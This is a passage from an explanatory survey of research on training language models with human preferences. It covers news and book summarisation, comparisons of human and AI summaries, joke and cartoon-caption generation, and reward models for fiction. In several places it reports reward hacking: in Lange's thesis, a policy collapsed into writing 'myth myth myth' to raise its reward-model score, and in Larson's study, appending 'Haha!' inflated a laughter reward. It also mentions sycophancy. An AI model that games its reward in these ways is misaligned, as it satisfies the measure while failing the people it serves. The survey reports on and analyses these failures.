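| 6.7B model fine-tuned on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model trained on Reddit preferences | 175 | 5.25 |
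| 6.7B model fine-tuned on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

A model trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts scored almost as well on news articles as a model fine-tuned on news, although its summaries were little more than half as long. It scored 0.84 points higher than the model fine-tuned on Reddit posts. Its summaries were also 48 characters longer than that model's, but judging from how the two models' scores rose with length, this explains at most about half of the difference. The raters' choices apparently taught the model something about summaries in general, not just about summaries of relationship posts.

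OpenAI went further and said that, after controlling for length, the model's news summaries rated higher than the references. This claim is less secure. The model's scores rose by 0.87 for every 100 characters, so its summaries would score about 6.5 at the references' length if the trend continued, but they were almost never that long. If we instead estimate how the references would score at 175 characters, their score falls only to about 5.35, which is still slightly above the model's.

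### What the reward model could detect

The researchers tested the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model on altered summaries. When they swapped people's roles, so that a summary might say the wrong person left, the model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. Such a change would barely affect the ROUGE score.

In a harder test, raters improved summaries while changing as little as possible, and other raters compared the versions without knowing which was which. People chose the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. (The paper's appendix gives slightly higher figures for both.) In one case, an editor corrected a summary that wrongly said the writer no longer liked a girl, and the reward model's score rose by 0.64. In another, a woman had smashed the writer's phone after he showed her a picture of his tarantula. The editor changed what he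 had lost from a friend to a phone, and the score fell by 0.64, although the edit was meant as an improvement.

So the reward model was sensitive to meaning, but it also favoured longer summaries. It became unreliable when the policy was trained too hard to maximise the reward, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Costs and criticism

Reinforcement learning for the larger model took 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for most of a year. The comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time and a great deal of the researchers' own. More data brought diminishing returns. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%.

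OpenAI argued that the method was still worth the expense for a specific task, because a small model trained on human preferences had beaten a much larger one that was not.

Four reviewers assessed *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which published their comments. They agreed that the results were impressive but found little new in the method, which came from the 2019 work. One wrote that the system was "unattainable to many researchers" because of its cost, and wanted more comparisons with other teams' summarisers. Another asked whether the team had tested its claim that collecting comparisons in batches was better than collecting them online, which it had not. A third wanted a direct comparison with the 2019 system and wrote that a close relationship with raters "cannot be a good contribution".

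That last criticism looks mistaken, given how poorly the 2019 raters' judgements had matched the researchers'. The complaint about missing comparisons is stronger, because testing old and new raters on the same model would have shown how much the rater programme helped. The reviewer raised the paper's score from 2 to 6 after reading the team's reply.

One reviewer also asked whether training on ROUGE might have worked as well, which would make human feedback unnecessary. The published paper tests this with best-of-N sampling. Summary quality stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower level, when selecting by ROUGE than when selecting by the reward model.

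Other researchers have since closely reproduced the experiment with the openly available Pythia models, so the method does not depend on OpenAI's own models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes this reproduction, including how the results change with model size.

### Summarising whole books

A rater can read a Reddit post in a minute, but would need many hours to read a novel before judging a summary of it. In 2021, Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by having models of up to 175 billion parameters summarise books in stages. A program cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarise again, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

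Raters wrote example summaries and compared the model's outputs at individual stages. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, either a passage from the book or a set of earlier summaries. The researchers estimated that having people read whole books would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

For its final test, OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) used the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the models could not have seen in training. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries and scored the models'. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received 6 out of 7, about the average for human-written summaries, and over 15% received a 5. On average, its summaries scored well below the human ones, though the largest preference-trained model clearly beat one that had only imitated demonstrations.

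The summaries often read like lists of events. Summarising in pieces also caused mistakes that raters could not easily catch. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A rater who sees only the same passage cannot spot the mistake. Summaries made this way may also miss themes that build up through details too small to include in any chapter summary.

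Training on the later stages did not help either, since a model trained only on the first section of each book's stages did about as well as one trained on all of them. The project showed that people can train a model on texts they have not read in full. It did not show that judging the parts is enough to produce a good whole. OpenAI cared about this because it expected people to need similar help from models when supervising other work that takes too long to check.

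### How current models compare with people

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources were Chinese web novels, research papers, groups of news articles, recorded academic talks and European Union laws. For each of 1,820 texts, three raters ranked six summaries without knowing who or what had written them. The human summary beat each model in 66% to 90% of pairings.

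People's summaries scored higher for information and for faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence. Earlier studies had often found that models matched or outperformed people. Liu and colleagues suggest that those studies asked for one overall preference, so fluent writing could make up for missing content. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own win rates also come from overall rankings.

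Better human summaries may partly explain the difference. Editors wrote the novel synopses and the legal summaries are official, so both meet a much higher standard than a TL;DR. But crowd workers who had up to two hours per text and no AI tools also wrote 120 new summaries that beat the models on information and faithfulness, by a wider margin than the original references had.

People's advantage over models was also larger for longer sources. When AI judges scored summaries of research papers for information, people's summaries beat the models' by 0.18 points on a five-point scale for the shortest third of papers and by 0.54 for the longest third. Liu and colleagues did not test social-media posts, so their results don't show whether a careful person would still beat a current model on something as short as the beach-date post. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap.

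Medical studies, some of which used older models, show smaller differences. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), human-written summaries came out slightly ahead and were the top choice in 52% of responses. The specialists correctly identified the human summary 64% of the time, so some may have favoured it because they thought a person had written it. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports a tie on a document about knee rehabilitation.

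Whether models' summaries leave out too much or include too much varies between studies. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that clinicians at a Dutch hospital found a model's summaries less complete but more concise than doctors', and gave both the same total score. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary-care records, the AI summaries omitted less, but only 40.5% of clinicians agreed that they were free of superfluous information, compared with 91.9% for clinicians' summaries.

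Although the model's summaries tied with the Dutch doctors' in total score, both reviewers trusted the doctors' summaries in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. For a patient's record, that gap in trust may matter more than the tie.

Readers may prefer a mixture of human and model writing. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of readers preferred research abstracts that a model had edited, while 27% to 28% preferred each of the alternatives, abstracts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Much of the preference for edited abstracts came from readers who knew how each abstract had been produced, 55% of whom chose the edited one.

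## Can human preferences teach a model to be funny?

Training on human preferences has helped models recognise which jokes an audience likes, but has done much less to help them write funnier ones. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand pairs of cartoon captions can pick the more popular caption about as often as experts do. When researchers used preferences to train a model to write jokes, the jokes usually improved little or not at all. Having a model write many jokes and then selecting the best has worked better.

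### Why jokes are hard to learn from ratings

A joke needs a surprise that turns out to make sense. *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, used news headlines in which people had changed one word to make them funny. One headline said that Puerto Rican migration could shape Florida politics for years. Human raters gave it 0.4 out of 3 when "Florida" was changed to "tree". Another said that Donald Trump has a button on his desk that summons a butler with a Coke. Changing "Coke" to "comb" scored 2.6, because readers know the jokes about his hair. Both words are unexpected, but only "comb" gives the reader something to work out. A reward model trained on ratings like these reversed the human ranking, predicting 2.94 for "tree" and 0.23 for "comb".

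Small differences in wording also matter. For a New Yorker cartoon of aliens in a shopping mall, the magazine's editors chose the caption "Oh sure, now you look at a map." GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, wrote "We travel light-years, and we still need directions!" Zhang and colleagues, who studied the magazine's caption contest, note that both captions make fun of lost aliens. The editors' choice also reminds readers of a driver who claimed to know the way.

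Finally, people disagree about what is funny. For *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) asked three people to choose the funnier joke in each of 60 pairs. All three agreed on 19 pairs (32%), compared with the 25% expected by chance. The choices were hard because most of the jokes were reasonably good, but a reward model has to make choices like these to improve a model that already writes passable jokes.

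### 284 million ratings of cartoon captions

Every week The New Yorker publishes a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in about 6,000 suggestions. Editors remove the offensive and hopeless ones, and visitors to a website rate the rest as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). Zhang and colleagues collected 284 million of these ratings from 365 contests.

With that many votes, individual disagreements matter much less. The website shows promising captions more often, partly to keep voters from getting bored, so a caption in the top 5% received 821 ratings on average. Most captions are not funny. The average rating was 1.21, and even the ten best captions in each contest averaged only 1.82.

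The researchers used the ratings to train Mistral 7B, a small open model that could already follow instructions but had no special training in captions. The model worked from written descriptions of the cartoons. For preference training, the researchers paired captions whose ratings were far apart, so that each pair had a clear winner.

Each version of the model then wrote ten captions for each of 91 new cartoons. GPT models compared each group of ten with ten human captions, first as whole groups and then by the best caption in each. The table shows how often the model's captions beat human captions ranked 1000 to 1009, which were still better than about five-sixths of the entries.

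| Model | Won as a group | Won on best single caption |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untuned | 11.5% | 3.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| RLHF | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| DPO | 17.6% | 14.3% |
| Best-of-N sampling | 21.4% | 3.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus, untuned | 81.9% | 63.7% |

The test used only 91 cartoons, so most of the Mistral figures have margins of error of several points, and DPO's lead over the untuned model on captions judged as a group could be chance. Its improvement on the best single caption is more convincing.

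Fine-tuning on human captions made the model worse. Zhang and colleagues blame the examples, most of which were not particularly funny even though they came from the top 1,000. The 2020 summarisation team had described the same problem with imitating typical writers.

The choice of model mattered far more than the training method. Even without any training on captions, Claude 3 Opus, one of the leading models of early 2024, made by Anthropic, did several times better than any version of Mistral 7B. The study therefore shows what preferences could add to a weak joke writer, but not whether they would help a strong one.

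### Why a good filter made a poor target

Best-of-N sampling, which picks the captions a reward model scores highest, almost doubled the untuned model's win rate when captions were judged as a group. RLHF, which trains the policy to maximise the same reward model's scores, left that win rate unchanged.

The different starting points partly explain this. RLHF and DPO began from the fine-tuned model, which had already fallen to 7.1%, so RLHF regained what fine-tuning had lost. Best-of-N sampled from the untuned model, so it avoided that drop.

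Zhang and colleagues confirmed that RLHF raised the reward model's scores, as intended. They suspect that the scores became unreliable as the policy's captions grew less like the human ones in the training data. A caption does not have to differ much for this to happen, since changing one word can ruin a joke.

DPO avoids this risk because it never needs a score for a new caption. The researchers hypothesized that this is why DPO did better than RLHF here, but they did not test it.

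The reward model was not an especially good filter either. Best-of-N improved the captions as a group, but the best caption in each group won 3.3% of the time, compared with 3.9% before filtering. The reward model could apparently remove weak captions but not identify an outstanding one. It also chose captions that were more alike.

### Whose sense of humour?

Zhang and colleagues asked a former cartoon editor of the New Yorker to compare each contest's ten most popular captions with those ranked 1000 to 1009. He picked the popular group 94% of the time. Workers recruited online picked it just under 60% of the time, and the best GPT judge 77.5%.

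An editor predicted the crowd's favourites better than members of the public did. This may be because the ranking averages hundreds of votes, which removes most of the quirks of individual taste, while each worker relied on their own taste. The workers also may not have shared the tastes of people who choose to vote in a New Yorker contest.

The same editor and six workers then compared Claude 3 Opus's captions with the ten most popular human ones. The workers preferred Claude's 35% of the time (the paper's text says 34%) and the editor 1.6% of the time. He found the human captions better phrased and more concise, "even independent from being funny". GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in the main experiment, preferred Claude's captions to the same ten human ones 54% of the time. It rated model-written captions much more favourably than people did, though its judgements may still be useful for comparing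 versions of Mistral with one another.

Experts do not always predict the crowd well. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) tested a professional with long experience of the contest, who got every answer right on tests built from finalist captions. On pairs taken from the crowd's ranking, the expert picked the more popular caption 60% of the time when the gap in rank was large and 40% when it was smaller. The round figures suggest that the expert judged few pairs, so the 40% may be no different from guessing. Vural and colleagues say the expert did worse on the crowd's ranking because experts look for originality and craft, while the crowd prefers jokes that more people can follow.

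A model trained on the ratings therefore learns to produce what the website's voters like. The magazine's editors look at the votes but make the final choice themselves. Researchers who wanted the model to match the editors' taste would need the editors' choices, and each contest provides only a few.

The top ten captions are also a harder comparison than they look, and a typical reader who entered the contest would lose to them nearly every time too. Those captions are the best of about 6,000, chosen by hundreds of thousands of votes, while Claude's went through no such selection. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, make this objection to many tests of machine humour.

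### Learning to judge captions

A reward model can only teach humour if it can recognise it, and preference data has clearly improved this recognition. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) made 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 New Yorker contests. Half the pairs combined a top-ten caption with one ranked 1000 to 1009. The other half combined a caption ranked 30 to 39 with one ranked 300 to 309, so the difference in quality was smaller. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to pick the caption that voters preferred.

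| Judge | Top 10 or 1000–1009 | 30–39 or 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with prompting only | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Average of five experts | 78% | 61.6% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The best expert was Bob Mankoff, the former New Yorker cartoon editor who created the contest. One caption in the paper says that the model beat him, but the paper's results show that it did slightly worse. The experts judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so the differences between them and the model are uncertain.

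Zhou and colleagues also tried to improve the model's choices without training it on preferences. Almost a quarter of the machine-written cartoon descriptions contained errors, such as mistaking a snake for a turtle, and correcting them raised accuracy from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations of each joke written by o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, raised it to 76%. Asking GPT-4o to answer as a particular kind of person hardly helped. Playing Mankoff made no difference, and playing a female lawyer gave the best result, at 76.5%.

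The model could explain jokes well before it could predict which ones voters would like. Mankoff and his colleagues would have little use for explanations of why a caption is funny from someone who always picked the wrong caption. To predict the votes, the model also needed to learn this particular audience's taste, which it did from examples of the audience's choices but not from a description of the audience.

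Vural and colleagues first trained a model on discussions of caption writing and on worked examples of how an expert might analyse a cartoon. They then rewarded it for choosing the right caption, referring to what was in the picture and analysing the joke in a suitable style. On an older set of caption pairs, their 72-billion-parameter model chose the crowd's favourite 76.1% of the time, up from 55.6% before training. A group of 21 ordinary people averaged 65.6%. On the closer pairs that Zhou's team had introduced, the model scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing.

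Both projects trained models to judge captions but did not measure whether this made the models better at writing them. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their model to pick the best of many machine-written captions. A team in a 2026 competition did something similar with jokes.

### Picking one joke out of fifty

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in which teams build systems for the same language task. Its first task for 2026, MWAHAHA, included writing jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese that responded to a news headline or contained certain words. People then voted on pairs of entries.

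Tikhonov and Ivanov thought modern models could already produce plenty of decent jokes, and the harder part was knowing which one an audience would like best. For each prompt, their system used GPT-5 and two Claude models to write 50 candidate jokes. The models first listed associations with the prompt, then combined them into jokes. The system removed jokes that broke the rules or nearly duplicated another, and a preference model ranked the rest.

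To build the preference model, the researchers showed a language model pairs of jokes that people had compared and asked how the jokes differed. They grouped thousands of answers into 17 features, such as wordplay, dark humour and a clear punchline. A language model then judged which joke in a pair had more of each feature, and a simple statistical model learned how much each feature mattered to the voters.

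The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. Its English rating of 1041 implies that it would win about 56% of votes against a system rated 1000, so its advantage over a middling rival may have been small. These results are for the whole system, including the strong models that wrote the candidates, so they don't show how much the preference model contributed.

The researchers hoped to adjust their model to the competition's voters after a trial round, but the schedule did not allow it, so they used 2,543 comparisons from their own joke-voting website instead. This could have made the model much less accurate, because preferences learned from one audience often predict another's badly. The table shows how often the preference model matched people's choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

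| Trained on | Tested on Reddit votes | Tested on paid raters | Tested on the joke website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| The joke website | 61% | 61% | 77% |

A model trained on Reddit votes was almost useless for predicting anyone else's choices. Reddit votes also depend on when a joke was posted and how many people saw it, so the model may have learned patterns in Reddit voting that have little to do with humour. A model trained on the paid raters' preferences was better at predicting other groups' choices. Some features, including a clear punchline and a broken expectation, mattered in all three groups.

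The 17 features also bear on whether people's taste in jokes can be put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, using 317 million votes, awards and editorial decisions in seven fields. They compared models trained directly on people's choices with models that could use only written criteria or only checks by a computer program. In humour, unusually, written criteria captured much of what people preferred, but programs captured far less. A language model with a good list of criteria may therefore be a reasonable judge of jokes, although the criteria did not capture about 15% to 39% of the predictable preference in humour, fiction and peer review.

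### Training joke writers in 2026

Lange returned to the New Yorker ratings with a newer small model, Qwen3-4B, and more recent training methods. He fine-tuned the model on highly rated captions and then trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several captions for the same cartoon, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A reward model fitted to the ratings scored the captions. Some versions combined this score with a formula that rewarded captions for being both surprising and relevant.

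None of this made the captions funnier. With cautious settings, over 70% of the captions were identical to those from the fine-tuned model. When Lange let the model change faster, the reward model's average score rose from 0.85 to 1.09, but the model being trained had started writing a single meaningless string, such as "myth myth myth", for every cartoon. PPO and DPO did not solve the problem either. To rule out a bug, he also rewarded the model just for writing captions of at least five characters, and that score rose as expected.

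The problem was therefore mostly the reward model, which picked the better of two captions only about 65% of the time and relied partly on features unrelated to humour. Some captions in the data included their author's social media name, and removing everything from the @ sign onwards raised the score of 70.5% of them. In one cartoon, hunters are camped on the back of a mammoth, and the voters' favourite caption was "Pachydermatologists". The reward model gave a higher score to "I prefer it to the spray", a skin-care joke that makes sense even to someone who hasn't noticed the hunters.

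Lange then asked 46 people to rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons, 920 rankings in all. The human-written caption came first 66.4% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 18.9% and the GRPO model's 14.7%. In direct comparisons between the two models, people were almost evenly split. The reward model had scored the fine-tuned model's captions above human ones in 61% of comparisons, while people preferred the human caption 75% of the time.

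Even the human captions did not suit everyone. Of the 42 participants who answered, 26 said that at least one cartoon had no caption they found funny. Most participants were under 30, and some asked for darker jokes or more references to popular culture.

Ajayi and Mitra also found no benefit from preference training, but for a different reason. They had larger models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts in the style of six characters, such as a cynic and an absurdist. Another language model, Llama 3.3, compared and ranked the jokes. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the ten best jokes for each prompt, then trained it further with either DPO or a version of GRPO that uses a fixed set of ranked jokes.

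With Llama as the judge, the fine-tuned model got a rating of 1128, the DPO model 1124 and the GRPO model 1071. A second AI judge rated the DPO model slightly above the fine-tuned model, but again the difference was within the margin of error. Both judges ranked the fine-tuned model above several much larger ones.

Preferences may still be useful for jokes despite this result. The fine-tuned model had already learned from the judge's preferences by imitating only the jokes that the judge ranked highest. DPO used the same rankings again, so it added little new information. The preferences also came from an AI model, which matched the majority choice of the researchers' three human evaluators on 58.3% of pairs. *HumorRank* (2026), a related study by the same researchers, found that the judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, though people do not agree very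 often when both jokes are good.

Not all human-written jokes are useful training examples either. When Ajayi and Mitra continued training the model on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, its rating fell from 1084 to 653, which implies that it would lose about 92% of contests with the earlier version. They think the model's jokes got worse because the comedian wrote the training jokes to be performed.

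*Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) returned to laughter as a reward, which MIT researchers had tried with their chatbots in 2019. A model chatted with a partner about everyday office tasks and was rewarded when a separate language model predicted that the partner would laugh. The prediction was easy to manipulate. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply made laughter almost 600 times as likely on average, according to the predicting model, and the partner's laughter earlier in the conversation also raised the predicted likelihood. A different reward, meant to detect replies that were surprising but understandable, accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies with their words in random order.

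Larson trained the model again, this time removing most signs of laughter from the text before scoring it. The combined score improved, mainly because fewer conversations failed basic checks such as staying on topic. The humour part of the score rose by 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. Nobody rated the conversations for humour, so people may not notice even that gain.

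### How newer models fare with people

Later models write much better jokes than Mistral 7B, but their choices of the funniest joke still differ from people's. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other leading models on 4,947 rounds of the party game *Cards Against Humanity*. In each round, a player picks the funniest of ten cards to fill the gap in a sentence. The models chose from the same ten cards.

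The five models picked the same card as the human player 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A program that ignored the sentence and always chose the most popular card would have matched the player 19% of the time. Pairs of models agreed with each other more often, 21% to 45% of the time. Four of the five models chose cards about bodies and sex more often than people did, and all five avoided cards about politics and identity. The models also favoured cards in certain positions on the list.

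The models are probably better than these figures suggest. Each round records one person's choice, and nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed. Even a program trained on players' choices reached only 19.8%, so the choices may depend largely on personal taste. The models also weren't trained on choices made by this game's players. Zhou's results with cartoon captions suggest that such training could help, though perhaps not much in this game.

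*Oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a prompt, shows a similar difference in taste. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025), people rated models' answers below middling human ones, while models rated them as highly as the best human answers. People tended to find answers funny when they could empathise with them. The models' funniness ratings correlated most strongly with novelty, and the models overrated irrelevant answers, much as Lange's reward model did with "tree politics".

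People enjoy some of the humour that models write. In *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), 12 raters scored cartoon captions out of 5, where 3 means moderately funny and 4 means funny. Captions from a system in which several model roles cooperate averaged 3.51 on one set of cartoons and 3.38 on another, while the best of six other methods scored 3.11 and 2.47. *Not Human, Funnier* (2026), a study of online stand-up comedy by AI, cites an earlier test that found models' jokes about as funny as human-written ones in several formats.

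These results are compatible with the editor's low opinion of Claude's captions, because matching an ordinary written joke is much easier than matching the best of 6,000. The voters in SemEval compared systems with one another, so the competition does not show how good the winning jokes were by human standards. Its strongest models date from 2025, as do those in the card game, and later models may have come closer to people's taste.

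## Can human preferences teach good fiction and literary style?

Human preferences can teach a model to predict which stories a particular group of readers will like, and using that model to choose among drafts improves the writing. There is less evidence that preferences can teach a model to write good fiction. The largest improvement in blind reading tests came from fine-tuning on novelists' books, with readers' preferences used only to measure it. In 2019, 5,000 comparisons were enough to make single sentences more vivid. But a story also needs a plot, characters and a voice, and readers may disagree about all three.

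### Turning Reddit votes into preferences

On the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, one user posts an idea for a story and others write stories based on it. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, used readers' votes on these stories to create 43,827 preference pairs for training reward models and 2,480 for testing them.

Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one, because older stories have had longer to collect votes. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. The longer story was still the more popular one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until this share fell to 50%.

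This filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test pairs. A version trained on 1.03 million pairs with that rule, but without balancing for length, reached 70% and had a strong bias towards longer stories. Both versions did worse than the same model trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs.

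The best reward models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, predicted the more popular story 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model without this training, was right 73% of the time. The researchers also read 50 pairs. Winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while losing ones tended to be dry or confusing. Grammar mistakes did not usually separate the two. So the votes seem to partly reflect the quality of the storytelling, at least as this forum's users see it.

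The reward model was less successful with machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Online workers preferred its best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%. This result is modest because the best and worst of 64 should be much easier to tell apart than two stories chosen at random.

### When both texts are correct

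A reward model can look like a good judge of writing if the worse text in each pair contains mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test built to remove this advantage. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, in genres from poetry to advertising. The researchers removed texts with serious grammar or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length.

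Eleven professional evaluators scored the texts from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. They first trained for eight hours, practising on 50 examples, discussing disagreements and checking how well their scores matched. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

The table compares three kinds of judge. Standard reward models only give scores, while generative reward models write out their reasoning before choosing. The researchers simply asked the third kind, general language models, to choose. Each range covers a model's separate results in English and Chinese, and guessing would give 50%.

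| Judge | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 52.7% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| Three generative reward models | 64.6% | 50.3% to 81.8% |
| Fourteen general language models | 53.9% | 42.0% to 68.7% |

A model with an accuracy close to 50% predicts which text the evaluators preferred about as well as guessing would. Yet reward models can reach 95% on RewardBench, a standard test that emphasises safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. Correctness is therefore part of what they have learned to reward, and the LitBench experiment shows that they readily learn to reward length too.

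The average for standard reward models is less reliable than it looks. One of the four was built for mathematics, and its English results are identical to another model's in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. But leaving out either model's results changes the average by less than one point. The texts were also only roughly matched for length, as the preferred English texts varied in length three times as much as the rejected ones.

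Ying and colleagues suggest that judging style may require a model to reason before it answers. Their evidence comes mostly from one generative model, which scored 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, while the other two scored between 50% and 63%. In the LitBench experiment, however, reasoning before answering lowered a generative reward model's accuracy from 78% to 72%.

Newer general models have not solved the problem. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested several on a sample of the same pairs. GPT-5.2 chose the preferred text 53% of the time, or 57% when given a list of criteria, and Qwen3-32B chose it 64% of the time.

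Nobody had trained these models on the evaluators' choices, so the results don't show that literary preferences are impossible to learn. Training on stories does help. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the preferred story from four, where guessing would score 25%. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%, and a much smaller reward model trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories scored 75%. But AI models proposed most of the correct answers, which people then checked, and AI models also chose the winner in about half the training pairs. Some of the 75% therefore reflects agreement with other AI models.

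### Learning from professional writers' edits

Researchers can also collect expert preferences by having writers repair a model's prose. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), professional writers edited paragraphs by three leading models of the time. They cut clichés, unnecessary exposition and awkward phrasing, in similar proportions for all three models. On average, they made about ten edits to paragraphs they scored 2 out of 10, and between two and three to those they scored 10.

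Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on 1,000 of these paragraphs, treating each edited version as preferred to the original. Both versions have the same content, so comparing them isolates the faults that the writer fixed, which was not possible with Gwern's pairs of unrelated tunes.

The researchers tested their best model on five collections of judgments, four by experts and one by the public.

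| What the judge compared | Reward model trained on edits | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI writing | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Long stories by people and AI | 80.6% | 56.2% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 37.8% |
| Two passages by people | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| Chatbot answers, judged by the public | 51.0% | 55.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 40.9% |

GPT-4o almost always chose AI writing over the human writing that experts preferred. Avoiding this mistake raised the reward model's average considerably, and without the first row the average falls to 68%. A program built only to detect AI writing averaged 65% across all five collections. The reward model's result on pairs where people wrote both passages is better evidence that it learned something about quality, because detecting AI prose doesn't help there.

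### Using preferences to improve the writing

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu also tested whether their reward model could improve a draft. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the professional writers' edits to find and rewrite weak phrases. For each of 100 drafts, the fine-tuned model produced 20 edited versions and the reward model picked the best.

Nine professional writers then ranked three versions of each text without knowing how the researchers had produced them. The version the reward model picked had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for a randomly chosen edit and 2.26 for the original draft. Choosing among the edits therefore improved the ranking more than editing alone, even though the researchers had already removed any edit that the reward model scored below the draft.

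The experts agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores differed by more than a point. Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that the edited writing had fewer faults but was still far below expert quality. This fits how they trained the reward model, since removing clichés does not add original ideas.

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) went further and used preferences to train the model that writes the stories. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of continuations, each written from character profiles, the story so far and an outline. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the same pairs twice, reversing their order the second time. It agreed with the screenwriters both times on only about 1,400 pairs, and the researchers used its explanations for those pairs to train a generative reward model.

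The reward model learned by trial and error from the remaining pairs and from extra pairs on which several leading models agreed. It agreed with screenwriters on 68% of a separate set of pairs. Li and colleagues then used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model with GRPO, the method Lange had tried on captions. They report that this model's stories were significantly better overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. However, the model had also received extra pretraining on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text, so its advantage over Gemini can't be credited to the preferences alone.

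A high score from a learned judge is not enough to show that stories have improved. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, Ling, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge on the LitBench pairs. They say such judges agree with people more than 75% of the time, a figure from the original LitBench work rather than a new test. After they trained a Llama model to stop echoing users' opinions, the judge preferred its stories to the original model's 88% of the time. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored stories against set criteria in a separate test, the model's average rose only from 40.2 to 42.0.

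### Blind tests with experts and ordinary readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI prose with new work by 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers and models imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. They all received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the passage's intended content. One task was to write in Ottessa Moshfegh's style about a narrator who keeps rewatching news footage of the September 11 attacks.

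The researchers first gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro only these instructions. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the passages without knowing which came from a model. The writers never judged their own passages.

The paper reports odds ratios, which divide the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Because each reader must pick one, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage. Experts' ratio of 0.13 for the quality of prompted AI writing therefore means that they chose it about 27% of the time, rather than the 12% that ordinary odds of 0.13 would imply. The table gives all the results as percentages.

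| Readers and question | Chose prompted AI | Chose fine-tuned AI |
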